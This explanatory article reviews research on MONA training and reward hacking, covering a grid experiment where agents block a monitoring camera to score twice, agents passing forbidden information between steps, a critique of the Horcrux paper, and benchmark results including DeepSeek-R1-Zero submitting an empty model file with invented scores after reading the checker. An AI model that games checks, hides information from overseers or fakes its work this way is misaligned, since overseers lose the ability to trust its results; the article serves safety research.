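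In a loan-application experiment, ordinary training taught the agent to pass information it wasn't supposed to use from one step to the next, while MONA training did not. The group also ran a series of auctions, expecting ordinary training to make two bidding agents collude. Under ordinary training, the agents explored ways to coordinate but settled into competitive bidding, as they did under MONA, so the experiment couldn't show whether MONA prevents collusion.

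### Blocking the camera

The third experiment uses a longer exploit. On a four-by-four grid, an agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera monitors the hole and ends the episode when it detects a box going in. Each box in the hole adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01, and an episode lasts at most 50 steps. The agent can get both boxes into the hole by first blocking the camera's view with one of them. Even if this takes all 50 steps, it earns 1.50, while the intended behaviour earns less than 1.

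The approval came from an ideal policy trained with a different reward, 1 for the first box and −1 for the second. An action's approval was the ideal policy's expected return afterwards, sometimes with random noise added. Farquhar and colleagues averaged ten training runs of each type with PPO, and Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, gives the final rates from the data they released:

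| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Pushes in one box | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The group also varied how many steps ahead the agent looked while keeping the approval perfect. The agent didn't block the camera when it looked one step ahead, but longer horizons made blocking more common. When the approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, it performed well at some horizons without blocking the camera.

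The range of safe horizons also depended on the exploit. In a version where blocking the camera took two or three boxes, the agent could look further ahead before it learned to block the camera. A designer usually won't know how many steps an undiscovered exploit needs, so a short horizon is the safe choice.

To check whether MONA worked only by keeping the agent from discovering the exploit, the group started training from a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA training removed the blocking in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch.

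The overseer in this experiment had an unusual advantage because its ideal policy already treated the second box as a mistake. The test-writing experiment is better evidence that MONA can prevent an exploit the overseer doesn't recognise.

### Approval based on outcomes

An easy way to estimate a step's usefulness is to let a model finish the task and see how well it does. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan experiment, using a model that was frozen during training. Although the agent couldn't coordinate with its own later step, it learned to influence the frozen model in much the same way, and the exploit returned.

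The group expects safety to decline as approval depends more on outcomes. The safest overseer judges whether an action would help if the overseer had to finish the task. A less restrictive one predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without observing what the agent does next. The test-writing and loan experiments mainly used the second kind.

The overseer could also use a better predictor, such as a prediction market, but traders might foresee that an exploit will increase the reward and bid up the action without explaining why. If the overseer lets the agent finish the real task and uses the final reward as approval, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

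This rules out some common sources of step rewards, such as process reward models trained on how often a solution succeeds from a given step. Those labels depend on outcomes, so they could bring back multi-step exploits even if the agent gets credit only for its current step.

### What one step can hide

The premise that short steps are easier to judge has less support. Farquhar and colleagues offer it as a practical argument but don't compare how well people judge steps and whole plans. Judging whether a step is useful also requires some idea of the plan it belongs to. Maths graders gave high scores to plans that the policy never carried out, and about a fifth of the web attempts that met all of MiRA's milestones still failed.

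However, the overseer only has to avoid approving bad steps more than good ones, which is easier than working out what each bad step is for. If it sees no benefit in pushing a box in front of the camera and gives more approval for pushing one towards the hole, the MONA agent has no reason to block the camera.

Some exploits still fit within one step. In the test-writing task, the agent can write code that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer without solving the problem. In a single reply, a chatbot can tell users what they want to hear. If the agent explains its action before the overseer approves it, the explanation may help the overseer, but it also gives the agent another way to mislead the overseer.

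The MONA paper recommends making each step as long as the overseer can judge accurately, but too short for the agent to do unacceptable harm within it. For very capable agents, that could mean very short steps, and nobody knows how short. The limit also has to come from outside the agent, because a policy that can merge its whole solution into one step, as some did with maths problems, could presumably turn a multi-step exploit into a single-step one.

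### The cost in capability

MONA removes useful surprises along with harmful ones, so a MONA agent can't be expected to learn a good strategy that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar et al. give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Top players first thought the move was a mistake, so a human overseer would probably not have approved it.

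MAXQ's near-door problem, in which an agent leaves a room by the nearest door even when another door gives a shorter route to the goal, is a small example of the performance that MONA can lose by not optimising for later steps. Dietterich's pseudo-reward can correct this by favouring the better door, much as approval in MONA favours actions that help later. Both methods need someone who knows roughly what the later steps require.

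The loss disappears when approval is perfect. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds a best policy for the immediate reward if approval equals the expected return under the best policy. If approval comes from an expert's expected return, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Imitation alone can't improve on the expert in this way, but MONA isn't guaranteed to find everything ordinary training might discover.

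In 2025, the group advised against using MONA for systems of the time, because people could still detect most reward hacking and correct the reward. They made an exception for designers who can't tolerate even rare, disguised failures and don't trust the monitor to catch them all.

### An attempt to learn the approval

There seems to be little independent work on MONA. Heath reran the simpler version of the camera experiment, which computes values in a table. The rates of 91.5% and 0.0% came from DeepMind's data, so they don't count as a replication of the neural-network results.

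In separate runs with PPO, Heath replaced the perfect approval with a learned one. One classifier predicted the chance of intended behaviour, and another predicted the chance of hacking. The approval was the difference between the two. In the best run, the agent never hacked but did what was intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it probably hadn't learned enough to do either.

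Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack, and that most configurations had only one run. The approval also relied on a classifier trained to recognise the exploit. Even a better result would therefore be weak evidence about exploits the overseer doesn't know about, which are the main reason to use MONA.

### The Horcrux claim

Sahoo and Junkin (2025) make a more direct claim for decomposition in *The Horcrux*. They say that their system detects reward hacking in embodied agents, such as robots, and that dividing tasks into 12 to 25 steps reduces reward hacking by 34%. A planner sets goals, a coordinator passes them on and several executors carry them out. Each part is a small language model in the style of GPT-2.

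Sahoo and Junkin trained the system on 1,000 samples from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot responses, and tested it on 50 more. The experiment involved no robot or simulated body. They divided hacking into four categories, with at most about 25 test samples in each. They compare their system's features with those of other approaches but report no results from a baseline system. They also don't explain what the 34% reduction is relative to.

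The measurements don't establish that the system reduced hacking either. The average proxy reward was −0.009 and the average true reward was −0.005, and the two rewards had a correlation of −0.28. What counted as hacking depended on thresholds chosen on validation data. One measure of hacking risk was 1 minus the agreement among the executors. The reported agreement was 0.164 with no variation, so this measure would be 0.836 for every sample and couldn't distinguish hacking from normal behaviour.

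The reported effect of dividing tasks is also inconsistent. Hacking was most common at about 4 to 8 steps and least common at 12 to 25, so moderate decomposition appeared to make it worse. The published settings divide tasks into 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, only one of which falls in the recommended range. Sahoo and Junkin acknowledge that the link is correlational and might reflect limits on the model's capacity. The design doesn't support claims about embodied agents or show that decomposition reduces reward hacking in general.

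### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have trained the same agent on the same task with and without human-defined subtasks and compared how often it hacked the reward. MONA compares two ways of assigning credit to the same steps. A fuller test would add an agent that writes its tests and code in one step for a single reward, which would show whether dividing the task reduces or increases reward hacking.

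The closest evidence comes from models that had finished training. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 language models released in 2024 and 2025 on data processing and programming tasks, including chains of up to seven linked subtasks. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two subtasks, somewhat more common in chains of three or four, and rose sharply at five.

Length may not be the cause, because in every type of task the fifth subtask was the first whose result the model couldn't check for itself. The sample was also small, with each model attempting only five chains of each length.

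Harder tasks also seem to encourage cheating. Thaman made subtasks harder without adding any new ways to cheat, so that a typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, from 11.8% to 19.6% for OpenAI's o3, for example. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tests five models on Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and a sliding-tile puzzle at five levels of difficulty. In most cases, the models cheated more as the game got harder.

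These results suggest that smaller, easier subtasks might make agents less likely to cheat, for a different reason from MONA's. But splitting a long task doesn't reduce the total amount of work, and neither study compared a whole task with the same task split into subtasks.

Agents can also exploit the subtasks themselves. In Thaman's tests, the most common type of exploit, at 31%, was skipping or faking required steps. In one case, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to prepare data, train a model and evaluate it. Instead, the agent read the checking program, found that it checked only for a model file and three scores, and submitted an empty file with invented scores.

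Thaman reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% by verifying each step explicitly, making the scoring stricter, protecting the scoring files and restricting the models' access to other files. The success rate hardly changed, going from 83.2% to 82.8%. Stricter, better-protected scoring had the largest effect of any single measure, reducing exploits by 41.5% on its own.
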